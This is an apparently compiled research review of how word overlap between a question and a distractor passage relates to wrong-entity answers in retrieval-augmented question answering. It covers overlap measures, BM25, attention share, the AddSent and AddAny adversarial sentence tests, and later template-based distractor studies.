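# Word overlap between question and distractor passage as a predictor of wrong-entity answers

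## The question, the measures and the two explanations

Retrieval-augmented question answering combines a search system with a language model. The search system, or retriever, fetches passages from a collection such as Wikipedia. These passages go into the model's prompt with the question, and the model uses them to write its answer. This lets the model use text it never saw in training and reduces invented answers. The weakness of the method is that the retriever also returns unhelpful passages.

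The gold passage is the passage that contains the correct answer. A distractor is a passage or sentence in the prompt that does not answer the question correctly. A model with both in its prompt sometimes gives a wrong-entity answer, which names a person, place or thing from a distractor. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) gives an example in which Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, was asked which movie has the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage pointed to *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage reported a popular belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and added that the belief was false. The model answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". It answered correctly when the second passage was instead about other Willie Nelson songs in other films.

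Of those two passages, the harmful one repeats the song title from the question and states that a film is not the answer. The harmless one does neither. A model could make this mistake by matching the question's words and repeating the film named beside them, or by processing the claim about the film without its negation. One example cannot show whether passages that repeat a question's wording cause wrong-entity answers more often than passages that only share its topic.

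To test whether word overlap predicts wrong-entity answers, an experiment needs to count those answers separately from other errors. Most experiments report only how far accuracy falls when a distractor is added to the prompt, but accuracy also falls when a model declines to answer, guesses from memory or names something found in no passage. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies a stricter rule to the RAMDocs benchmark, failing any answer that contains an entry from a prepared list of wrong answers. The result is still an accuracy figure that doesn't separate copied answers from other errors. *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (2026) comes closer. On two of its datasets, it keeps only questions for which the right candidate and at least one wrong candidate each appear in at least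 a tenth of the top twenty passages, and it drops cases where a "wrong" candidate would also be an acceptable answer. Amiraz and colleagues show the model one irrelevant passage, tell it to abstain if the passage holds no answer, and measure the probability that it fails to abstain. This probability doesn't show which answer the model would give.

*RaCoT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest figure to a count of wrong-entity answers. The study added passages that were worded like the question but irrelevant to it, then recorded how many answers explicitly relied on them. The rate was 18% and 24% on two question sets for the paper's own method, and as high as 57% for the methods it was compared with. However, no comparison group received passages that shared the question's topic without its wording, and the paper barely describes how the distractors were made, so the 57%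 could be due as much to topic as to wording.

### Measuring the match between question and passage

Word overlap is the share of the question's words that also occur in the passage. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, write it as

|Q ∩ C| / |Q|

where Q stands for the words of the question and C for the words of the passage, or context. One of their examples, "Where is Royal and Western Infirmaries located?", scores 5/8 against its passage. The question has seven words, so the count apparently includes the question mark. They also keep stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), on the ground that these too can point to the answer. Other researchers drop them, which changes the numbers.

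One invented example illustrates all the measures. The question is "Which architect designed the Harlow town library?" The gold passage reads "The Harlow town library was the work of Anna Reyes." Distractor A reads "The architect who designed the Marlow town library was Tom Birch." Distractor B reads "Peter Lund drew up plans for several public buildings in Harlow, among them its swimming baths." Without stop words, the question has five words: architect, designed, Harlow, town, library.

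| Passage | Overlap, content words | Overlap, all words | Longest shared run of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (Anna Reyes) | 3/5 | 4/7 | 4: "the Harlow town library" |
| Distractor A (Tom Birch) | 4/5 | 5/7 | 2: "designed the", "town library" |
| Distractor B (Peter Lund) | 1/5 | 1/7 | 1: "Harlow" |

Distractor A matches the question better than the gold passage does, and the only content word it lacks is "Harlow", which identifies the library the question is about. It is a same-pattern distractor, a sentence built like one that would contain the answer but with a different entity in it. The sentence is true, but it answers a question about a different library. A sentence claiming that Tom Birch designed the *Harlow* library would be a different case, because it would give a rival answer to the question asked.

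An overlap of 4/5 is higher than usual. According to *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025), questions in SQuAD, a reading test whose answers appear word for word in the passage, share on average 53% of their words with that passage. The average is 46% in OneStopQA, a test with passages of similar length. Overlap with the *gold* passage also seems to make questions easier. Shinoda and colleagues split SQuAD questions at an overlap of 0.3 and tested BERT, a small language model from 2018. On their development set, BERT matched the reference answer exactly for 80.7% of the questions above 0.3 and 72.3% of the rest. On their test set the gap was much smaller, 73.2% against 70.9%. These tests added no distractor, so they are only indirect evidence on whether overlap with a distractor predicts wrong-entity answers. They are relevant because a model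 that uses shared words to find the right sentence could choose the wrong one when another sentence shares more words with the question.

The last column of the table uses a measure from *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), the longest n-gram (an unbroken run of n words) that the question and passage share. This measure reverses the ranking, placing the gold passage above Distractor A, because the wrong town name breaks A's match in the middle. Any claim that "overlap" predicts an error therefore depends on which measure of overlap the researcher used.

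BM25, a ranking formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, is word overlap with refinements. For each question word that occurs in the passage it adds

idf × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/L̄))

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and L̄ is the average length in the collection. The factor idf is large for words that few passages contain. The constant k₁ is usually between 1.2 and 2, and b is usually between 0.5 and 0.8. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. With k₁ at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence gives 0.45 of the word's full weight, two give a total of 0.63 and three a total of 0.71. Suppose the weights in the library example are 7 for "Harlow", 4 for "architect", 3 for "library" and 2 each for "designed" and "town". Before the adjustments for length and repetition, the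 gold passage then scores 12, Distractor A 11 and Distractor B 7. BM25 would rank A right behind the gold passage, which makes A a hard negative, meaning a passage that a retriever ranks highly although it doesn't contain the answer.

None of these measures captures topical relatedness, the closeness of subject matter whether or not the words agree. Researchers measure that with embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar content. The similarity score is the dot product of two vectors or the cosine of the angle between them. Wan and colleagues ran an embedding model called TAS-B over each web page in windows of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and kept the window whose vector had the highest dot product with that of the question. The score is convenient, but relatedness has no natural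 single scale. Distractor A is about the right kind of building in the wrong town, and Distractor B is about the wrong building in the right town, so readers could reasonably disagree about which is closer to the question.

### Why overlap and relatedness usually rise together

Passages that share a question's topic also tend to share its words, partly because people who write about the same thing use the same words. A passage about the Harlow library, for example, can hardly avoid "Harlow" and "library". Retrieval also strengthens the link, because a retriever selects passages for a high score. The passages that reach the model therefore tend to share both the question's topic and its words, and few share only one.

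A less obvious reason is that embedding scores respond to wording as well as meaning. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with triplets: an original text, a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a near-copy with a changed meaning. A model passed if it placed the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either was to the near-copy. General-purpose language models often failed, at every depth of the network. Models trained to produce embeddings passed almost every time when the near-copy differed in a named entity, but did poorly when it differed in an attribute such as colour or in who did what to whom. So a good embedding model may well distinguish Harlow from Marlow but still score other passages too high when they share wording but differ in meaning.

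Something similar happens with single words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared activity inside nine language models and found that the same word form used with two different meanings produced more similar activity than two different words with the same meaning.

Embedding-based retrievers also have this tendency. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 250 pairs of documents. One document in each pair repeated the name from the question but lacked the answer, while the other contained the answer among unrelated sentences. Every retriever scored the document with the answer higher in fewer than 10% of pairs. The two documents also differed in length and in the position of the name, so literal matching does not account for the whole result. In a separate test that changed only the form of a name, scores were also higher when the question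 and document used the same form.

Word overlap and embedding similarity differ to some extent. *What the Query Remembers* (2026), a study of search in classical Arabic poetry, rewrote queries and tracked which measure better predicted the change in retrieval success. Word overlap was the better predictor for only one of the ten systems, BM25. Embedding scores evidently capture information that word counts miss. Still, a researcher who compares "high-similarity" with "low-similarity" distractors cannot assume that wording stayed constant.

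### Two explanations and what each predicts

The first explanation, pattern-matching copying, is that the model finds text that matches the question's wording and repeats the entity attached to it. It would answer "Tom Birch" because his name appears next to "architect", "designed" and "town library". The second explanation, semantic confusion, is that the model mistakes the distractor's meaning for an answer, whatever its wording. In that case, it would choose Tom Birch because he designed a small-town library and the model confuses one town's library with another's.

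Papers often assert the first explanation without testing it. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) altered one document in a set of passages that had supported a correct answer, found that accuracy fell, and attributed the drop to reliance on lexical overlap and on knowledge stored in the model. Semantic confusion would explain the drop just as well. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a manipulation for which they predict different results, and there are three candidates.

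One way to separate the two explanations is to paraphrase the distractor. "Tom Birch drew the plans for Marlow's public reading rooms" means nearly the same as Distractor A but has no content words in common with the question. Answers of "Tom Birch" should become rare if the model copies by pattern, but continue at about the old rate if it confuses meanings. However, paraphrasing can also change the meaning. Shinoda and colleagues lowered overlap automatically by swapping in synonyms, and their program turned "How many documents remain classified?" into "How many text file remain classified?" If errors drop after a rewrite like that, the cause could be the lower overlap or the damaged meaning.

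The reverse manipulation keeps the wording and changes the topic. "Architect, the board game that Tom Birch designed, is on loan at the Harlow town library" contains all five content words but has nothing to do with who designed a building. Copying predicts that the model will still answer "Tom Birch", while semantic confusion predicts that it will mostly stop doing so. Here the copying explanation must be more exact than usual, because two versions of it predict different results. If the model responds to question words anywhere near a name, this passage should cause at least as many wrong answers as Distractor A. If the model needs the question's sentence pattern, in which "designed" comes directly before the library, this passage should cause fewer, because it breaks that pattern.

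The third manipulation keeps the passages the same but changes the answer format. Instead of writing a name, the model picks a letter from a list of options, or answers yes or no to "Did Anna Reyes design the Harlow town library?" If plain copying causes the errors, they should become less common, because neither "C" nor "no" appears beside the matching words in the passage. Errors caused by confusion about meaning should persist, since a model that has conflated the two libraries will choose Birch's letter as readily as it wrote his name. This is the weakest of the three tests because a model could first select "Tom Birch" by copying and then look up his letter, and because a new format can make the whole task easier or harder for reasons unrelated to distractors.

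Both explanations could also be right, each for some of the errors. A model might copy when the wording matches closely and confuse meanings when it doesn't, in which case the useful result would be the size of each effect. The direct way to measure this would be to use distractors with every combination of high or low overlap and high or low relatedness, and count how often the answer names the distractor's entity. No published study appears to do all of this, but existing experiments do parts of it. Some change both properties at once. For example, *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compares passages that a model wrote to answer the question wrongly with passages taken from other questions, and the two groups differ in wording, in topic and in whether they contain a rival answer.

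### Attention and the share that reaches the evidence

Both explanations need some route by which a distractor gains influence inside the model, and the usual candidate is attention. When a model is about to produce the next token of its answer, components called attention heads give every earlier token a score. Each head then takes in information from those tokens in proportion to the exponential of the score. For a piece of evidence with score s*, the attention share is

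share = exp(s*) / Σ exp(s)

with the sum running over all tokens, the evidence included.

Suppose one evidence token has a score of 5 and 100 neutral tokens have a score of 0. Since exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1, the evidence gets 148/248 of the attention, or about 0.60. Adding one distractor token with a score of 4.5, whose exponential is about 90, lowers the evidence's share to 148/338, or about 0.44. The distractor takes about a quarter of the attention even though it scores lower than the evidence. A second token like it would lower the evidence's share to about 0.35, a smaller drop than the first one caused.

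Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, prove this diminishing pattern for a prompt that mixes strong and weak distractors. They also measured the scores in the few heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that do most to locate relevant text. The gold passage scored about 2 to 3 points above related passages and 7 to 10 above filler sentences about grass and sky. The two gaps differ by 5.83 on average, so one token of a related passage has as much weight in the sum as about 340 tokens of filler. But they had retrieved the related passages with BM25, so these shared the question's words as well as its topic, and the filler shared neither. The measurement therefore shows that such passages compete strongly for attention, but not whether their scores come from the shared words or the shared topic.

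A low share also need not lead to a wrong-entity answer. In the worked example, 90 extra neutral tokens would lower the evidence's share to 0.44, as the one distractor token did, but would give the model no rival name to repeat. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) observed this kind of dilution in a real model, where added background text lowered the attention on the supporting tokens. A distractor differs because the lost attention goes to tokens that can supply a rival name. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant details added, and found that it put far more attention on distractor tokens in the problems it got wrong than in those it got right. This is a correlation, so heavy attention to the distractor may have caused the errors or may have accompanied a difficulty with another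 cause.

The formula also doesn't show why a token scores 4.5. An induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and promotes what followed it, could raise the score of "Tom Birch" just by matching words, and a paraphrase would remove this effect. A head that responded to the idea of a building's designer would raise the score by the same amount, and would still do so after the paraphrase.

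## Inserted sentences in early reading-comprehension tests

Before retrieval-augmented question answering became common, researchers studied distractors by adding them to reading tests by hand or with a program. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence to the end of a Wikipedia paragraph and checked whether models still answered correctly. Their tests had no retriever, and the models are now obsolete, but Jia and Liang recorded how often a wrong answer came from the added sentence, which most later studies did not.

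The questions came from SQuAD, which has 107,785 of them, each about a single paragraph. Models of that period did not write their answers. They selected a span, an unbroken run of words, from the paragraph. A model therefore could not decline to answer or guess from memory, and every wrong answer was a piece of the text in front of it. The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

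P is the share of the words in the model's answer that are also in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave. If the reference answer is "Denver Broncos" and the model answers "Broncos", P is 1 and R is 1/2, so F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the 100-point scale that most papers use.

### How AddSent builds a distractor

AddSent is the paper's main test. In its best-known example, a paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" BiDAF Ensemble, a group of neural reading models that answer jointly, correctly chose "John Elway". Its answer changed to "Jeff Dean" when the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to the paragraph.

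AddSent produces such sentences in four steps:

1. A program alters the question, so that the new sentence cannot answer the original one. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and replaces names and numbers with their nearest neighbours in GloVe, an early set of word vectors. In the example, "38" became "37", "Super" became "Champ" and "XXXIII" became "XXXIV".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. There are 26 types, each with one fixed fake answer. For a person it is "Jeff Dean".
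3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the right answer. The words "jersey number" have no source in the Jeff Dean question, so a crowdworker probably supplied them.

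AddSent then runs the model on each of the approved sentences (at most five) and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, adds a randomly chosen approved sentence instead, so it needs no access to the model.

The Jeff Dean sentence follows the question's pattern but shares few of its words. Without stop words, the question has six words: name, quarterback, 38, Super, Bowl, XXXIII. The Dean sentence contains two of them and the Elway sentence contains four, so a count of exact words would have picked the right sentence. Two features outside that count favour Dean. The replacement words are close to the originals in vector space, so a model that uses word vectors would find near-matches where the count finds none. Also, "Quarterback" comes right before "Jeff Dean", while the sentence about Elway never calls him a quarterback. Because AddSent varies exact wording,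 near-synonyms, sentence pattern and answer type at once, its results can't show which of them misled the model.

### How far accuracy fell, and where the wrong answers came from

Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on AddSent, where the best model scored 46.6. The average on AddOneSent was also 46.6, so about 10 of the 39 points lost on AddSent came from choosing the worst sentence for each model, and the other 29 came from adding any approved sentence.

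These figures understate the loss on questions that had a distractor, because some questions received none. If the crowdworkers approved no sentence, the test kept the original paragraph. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, counted 787 questions with altered paragraphs in the released AddOneSent data, out of the 1,000 that Jia and Liang had sampled. If the remaining 213 were unchanged, an average loss of 39 points over all 1,000 means an average loss of about 50 points on the other 787.

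People did far better. Jia and Liang had three crowdworkers answer each of the same questions and took the majority answer. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 on AddOneSent, a loss of 3.4 points. It fell to 79.5 on AddSent, mostly because that test keeps the worst result from up to five candidate sentences, which gives people up to five chances to make an ordinary mistake.

The error analysis supports this interpretation. It covers questions that a model or person answered correctly before the insertion and incorrectly after it. The four main models chose a span in the inserted sentence in 96.6% of these failures, while people did so in 27.3%.

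The 96.6% figure only approximates the share of wrong-entity answers because it counts spans, not entities. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the inserted sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption", which is a word from the question and not an entity. BiDAF's single version also chose spans of more than 29 words in 5.0% of its failures, because it picks the start and end of an answer independently and sometimes only the end fell in the distractor.

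Jia and Liang also checked 100 failures of BiDAF Ensemble by hand. The inserted sentence had a changed name in 75 of them, an antonym in 33 and a changed number or date in 17, with some sentences in more than one group. Only one of the 100 sentences could pass as a real answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". The typical error was to accept a statement about the wrong entity when the rest of the statement matched the question. Pattern-matching copying predicts this error, but so does semantic confusion, because a model with a vague grasp of the text might treat the Champ Bowl and the Super Bowl as the same event.

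### Question words without a meaning

Two further tests come closer to separating the explanations because the text they insert is meaningless. AddAny appends ten words in any order. It starts with random common words and goes through the ten positions one at a time. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected F1 the most. It repeats this for up to six rounds, adding four new starting points if three rounds are not enough. The resulting text is full of question words. AddCommon runs the same search but uses only the 1,000 most frequent English words, so it can insert a question word only if that word is among them.

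Jia and Liang ran both on four models, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and of a similar system called Match-LSTM.

| Test | What it adds | Fitted to the model? | Average F1, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | A grammatical sentence modelled on the question | No | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The same, worst of up to five | Slightly | 31.3 |
| AddAny | Ten words, question words allowed | Heavily | 6.7 |
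| AddCommon | Ten common words | Heavily | 46.1 |

The 39-point difference between AddAny and AddCommon is the best evidence in the paper that wording alone has an effect. Both use the same search procedure, and neither produces a claim that a reader could mistake for an answer, but only AddAny can use words from the question. The difference is hard to explain by semantic confusion, at least if that requires a distractor with a meaning.

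AddAny fits each word sequence to the weaknesses of one model, and the sequences did much less harm to other models. Those built against the single Match-LSTM model cut its F1 to 7.6, but the other three models still scored between 54 and 61. Across all twelve pairings in which one of the four models was tested on sequences built against another, F1 averaged 51. AddSent sentences transferred far better, with F1 averaging about 36 on models they were not chosen for and 31 on the intended ones. Gibberish containing question words therefore does seem to lower F1 in general, by some 25 points here, but the drop to 6.7 depends on fitting the sequences to the model. Jia and Liang did not test AddCommon sequences on other models, so it is unclear how much of the 25-point drop the question words caused, and any ten stray words might have caused some of it.

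A second limit, which matters more for wrong-entity answers, is that the AddAny and AddCommon results are only F1 scores. The 96.6% figure comes from AddSent, and there is no matching count for the gibberish, which often contains no rival name to copy. A model that loses the right answer under AddAny may have chosen a string of question words or a different phrase from the original paragraph. The AddAny results therefore show that matching words can lead a model away from the right answer, but not whether they lead it to a particular wrong entity.

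### The distractor's overlap relative to the gold text

Jia and Liang also asked why the model still answered some questions correctly after AddSent inserted a sentence. They again used only questions that the model had answered exactly right before the insertion, which removes much of the difference in basic difficulty between questions.

One factor was the match between the question and the *original* paragraph. For BiDAF Ensemble, 41.5% of the successes shared a 4-gram with that paragraph, compared with 21.0% of the failures. The other factor was question length. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the successes and 11.8% of the failures. Jia and Liang's explanation is that AddSent always changes at least one word of the question. A question with three content words has at most two left to share with the distractor, whereas one with ten may still have nine.

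Both findings fit the idea that the risk of error depends on how well the distractor matches the question compared with how well the gold text does. A shared 4-gram improves the gold text's match, and a short question weakens the distractor's. BERT's higher accuracy on questions that overlap more with their passage, in tests without distractors, also agrees with this idea. If the idea is right, a distractor's overlap score alone is a poor predictor of errors. For example, a distractor with an overlap of 3/5 may be harmless when the gold sentence has 5/5 but cause errors when it has 1/5.

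Question length does not explain the 4-gram result. Longer questions have more chances of a match, since an eight-word question contains five 4-grams and a fourteen-word question contains eleven, but the successes were shorter and still matched more often.

This account remains an inference, because Jia and Liang measured each factor separately and never calculated the difference between the two overlaps for each question. They also do not say whether the successes include questions that received no inserted sentence, which a model would pass automatically. AddSent inserts nothing when it finds no word to change. This presumably happens more often with short questions, and could account for some of the length effect. In the Jeff Dean case, the gold sentence shared more exact words with the question than the inserted sentence did, but the model still answered from the inserted one. If relative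 overlap matters, it probably has to include near-matches such as "37" for "38".

### Training on the distractors

If inserted sentences mislead a model because its training data contained none, training on them should help. Jia and Liang generated raw AddSent sentences for the SQuAD training set, without crowdworkers to save money, and trained the single BiDAF model from scratch on the original and altered examples together. Its F1 rose from 34.8 to 70.4 on AddSent and fell slightly, from 75.8 to 75.1, on ordinary SQuAD questions.

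A later test, AddSentMod, moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used new fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The distractors matched the question's wording as closely as before. The retrained model scored 39.2, only slightly above the 34.3 of a model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to skip the last sentence and to avoid a few familiar fake answers, neither of which involves checking whether a sentence is about the right game. Because AddSentMod changes both details at once, it is unclear from the scores which habit mattered more.

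### Later models on the same tests

The later results below come from models released in 2023 or earlier, which are far weaker than those in use in 2026. These results show the direction of change since 2017, but they can't replace a test of current systems.

According to Gupta and colleagues, the released AddSent and AddOneSent files also contain the 1,000 original questions without any distractor, which need to be removed before scoring. Not every study has removed them, which complicates comparisons. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) reports an F1 of 71.0 and an exact-match score of 62.7% for a fine-tuned model on all 1,787 questions in the AddOneSent file. Exact match was 45.3% on the 728 questions that the study classes as distracting and 74.7% on the rest.

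Gupta and colleagues did remove the clean questions. They fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the best result on AddOneSent was an F1 of 85.0, which is 8.8 points below the same model's score on ordinary SQuAD. Mistral-7B, a small open language model, had no fine-tuning and saw eight worked examples in its prompt. It scored 74.2, a loss of 9.9 points. The sixteen models of 2017 had lost 29 points on average, or roughly 37 if one counts only the questions with a distractor. (On AddSent the later scores were almost the same, 84.1 and 74.1. Gupta and colleagues seem to have scored every released sentence and not the worst one for each model, so these don't compare directly with 36.4.)

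The loss has therefore shrunk to perhaps a quarter of its former size. The reason is harder to establish, because F1 doesn't show whether a model used the paragraph or recalled an answer seen in training. Larger models may interpret the paragraph more accurately, but SQuAD has also been on the web since 2016, so its questions and answers may have been in their training data.

The one recent attempt to classify errors on AddSent is hard to use. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter model that matched the reference answer exactly on 54.0% of AddSent questions and 78.2% of ordinary ones. They attribute 20.7% of its errors to the distractor. This is not directly comparable to Jia and Liang's 96.6%, which counts only questions that a model had first answered correctly. The 20.7% covers every error, and nearly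 a third of those were partial answers such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos". The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since 2,089 errors on 3,560 questions would put accuracy at 41%, not 54.0%.

The same study reports that a larger ELECTRA model scored 88.4% on AddSent after training on a mixture of clean and altered questions. The mixture included 10,570 clean questions, the same number as in the SQuAD development set, from which Jia and Liang drew their test questions. The model had therefore probably seen much of the test in training, so its score is weak evidence that the problem is solved.

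Results with longer distractors suggest that what misleads models has changed. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They first tried AddDoc, a 2019 successor of AddSent that adds whole paragraphs worded like the question. AddDoc had badly hurt earlier fine-tuned models, but it did not lower F1 for any of the three language models. F1 rose from 50.3 to 51.7 for Llama-2-13B and from 53.9 to 54.6 for Llama-2-70B, and stayed at 58.0 for Mixtral.

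Bhuiya and colleagues built distractors that form a complete but false chain of reasoning. One question was how many people fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played their home games. They changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write two paragraphs, one placing the playoff games in a "Maple Leaf Arena" and the other giving that arena room for 4,500 spectators. Adding such paragraphs to the prompt lowered F1 from 77.2 to 52.7 for GPT-3.5 and from 67.7 to 53.2 for Llama-2-70B. GPT-4's F1 fell by 14 points when the prompt included four of these paragraphs.

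They conclude that language models tend to ignore misleading wording but have trouble with misleading reasoning. The claim about wording is too strong, because the false chains also repeat much of the question. For example, the paragraph about the playoff games contains "Lewiston", "Maineiacs", "arena" and "games". Together, the two tests show that similar wording did little harm in a stand-alone paragraph, while a false chain leading to an answer did a lot, some of which may have come from its wording.

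One comparison by Bhuiya and colleagues bears more directly on wording. In some prompts, all the false paragraphs imitated only the second step of the question, so more of them resembled the question and the sentence with the answer, but they didn't form a connected chain. GPT-3.5 lost 16 F1 points on these prompts instead of 24, and the other language models also lost less. Longformer, an older type of model that the researchers had fine-tuned on HotpotQA, lost 24 points instead of 20. They take this as a sign that the fine-tuned model relied more on matching words than the language models did. That is plausible, although they report only F1 and don't count how many answers came from the false paragraphs.

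## Tests that vary shared topic, sentence pattern and name separately

AddSent changed a distractor's words, sentence pattern and answer type together. Later researchers built distractors from templates, which let them change one property at a time. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with school arithmetic, adding one irrelevant sentence just before the question in each of 100 easy problems. One problem asks how many more tickets Jeanne needs for three fairground rides. The added sentence is either on-topic, giving the distance that someone "rides" to the bus station every day, or off-topic, giving someone's shoe size. The person it mentions is either linked to Jeanne, such as "Jeanne's father", or a stranger, such as Ada.

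Topic made a larger difference than name repetition. With step-by-step reasoning, code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, solved 63.1% of the problems when the added sentence was on topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. It solved 68.3% when the sentence repeated a character's name and 76.6% when it didn't. Two other prompting methods gave topic gaps of 13 and 19 points, and name gaps of 1 and 8. But the on-topic sentence also repeats some of the problem's wording, since Jeanne "wants to ride" and her father "rides", so shared words may account for part of the topic gap. Shi and colleagues mention misuse of the irrelevant number as a common error, but they don't count it.

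*Lost in the Noise* reports a similar pattern in newer reasoning models. Accuracy fell and the models' reasoning grew longer as the embedding similarity between question and distractor rose. The comparison pools random documents, random chat history and hard negatives, so the more similar distractors were probably also of a different type from the less similar ones.

### A repeated keyword with no rival name

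*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that hides one relevant sentence in a long text and words it as differently as possible from the question. For example, the question might ask who has been to Dresden when the text mentions only that someone lives beside the city's opera house. In one experiment, Modarressi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence that repeats a keyword from the question.

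With this distractor sentence in the text, GPT-4o's effective length fell from about 8,000 tokens to 1,000. Effective length is the longest text at which a model keeps most of its short-text accuracy. On short texts that included the distractor, GPT-4o still scored 93.8% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 84.4%. The harm from a single matching word therefore depended heavily on the amount of surrounding text.

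The added sentence names no character, so these errors can't be wrong-entity answers taken from it. The result resembles AddAny, in which question words led models to miss the right answer without necessarily supplying another one. *NoLiMa* is also an extreme case. Its gold sentence shares almost no words with the question, so a distractor that repeats even one keyword is the better match. Gold passages in ordinary retrieval usually share several words with the question.

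### Four kinds of distractor at one length

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing topic, pattern and name separately. Each prompt contains 300 short records about characters from fantasy novels, and only one, the gold record, answers the question. A typical question is "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?", and the gold record gives Dragonstone. The model must return the answer and the identifier of the record that supports it.

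The other 299 records are of one kind per prompt:

- Unrelated filler consists of catalogue notes about objects, such as a dragon egg.
- Same-domain records give facts from the same fictional world about other things, such as battles or geography.
- Same-pattern records use the gold record's exact template, "Authoritative record: X's castle is Y", for clearly different characters.
- Near-alias records use that template too, but for characters who share the gold character's surname, such as Robert and Renly Baratheon.

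Neutral filler text brings every prompt to between 20,000 and 21,000 tokens. The gold record appears equally often near the beginning, middle and end of the prompt. Each question appears once with each kind of distractor.

To check how similar the names were, Ghaffari and colleagues split each name into trigrams (runs of three characters) and computed

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the trigram sets of the two names. "Stannis Baratheon" has 15 trigrams, counting the space as a character, and "Robert Baratheon" has 14. They share 8, out of 21 different ones in total, so their similarity is 8/21, or 0.38. The table gives the average for each kind of distractor and each model's accuracy, with the number of scorable answers in brackets.

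| Distractors | Name similarity | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated filler | 0.004 | 100% (51) | 100% (60) | 100% (about 22) |
| Same domain | 0.005 | 100% (36) | 100% (60) | 100% (about 20) |
| Same pattern | 0.010 | 88.9% (36) | 96.7% (60) | about 85% (about 16) |
| Near-alias | 0.317 | 100% (32) | 98.3% (60) | about 89% (about 14) |

Shared topic alone did no measurable harm. Records with the same sentence pattern did the most damage to all three models, more than records with near-identical names. Simple word overlap doesn't easily explain this, because the records with near-identical names share more words with the question. The question's three content words are Stannis, Baratheon and castle. A same-pattern record shares only "castle", while a record with a near-identical name also shares "Baratheon".

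Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the first name remains a useful cue in the near-alias records, while records with identical structure have fewer distinguishing features. This doesn't explain the difference, because both kinds of record have the same structure, and the same-pattern records differ from the gold record in surname as well as first name. Another possible explanation is that the near-alias prompts contained fewer distinct rivals. No family in these books has 299 members, so the prompts presumably repeat or invent characters, but the protocol doesn't specify which.

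Chance could also explain the results. Claude Sonnet 4's 88.9% is four wrong answers out of 36, and GPT-4.1 made two errors on same-pattern records and one on near-alias records. Only Claude's drop from the baseline is statistically distinguishable from zero, at 11.1 points (95% interval 2.8 to 22.2). Ghaffari and colleagues did not test the difference between same-pattern and near-alias records. For Claude, Fisher's exact test on four errors in 36 against none in 32 gives a p-value of about 0.12, treating the two groups as independent. Timeouts and usage limits also removed 35% of Claude's calls, and Gemma's server rejected 96% of its calls, so the remaining answers may not be typical.

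Claude cited the gold record's identifier in 88.9% of same-pattern prompts, the same as its accuracy, which suggests that it took its four wrong answers from the wrong records. GPT-4.1 cited the gold record's identifier every time, even when its answer was wrong, so its two errors seem less likely to have come from choosing the wrong record. The study doesn't report how many wrong answers matched a value in a distractor.

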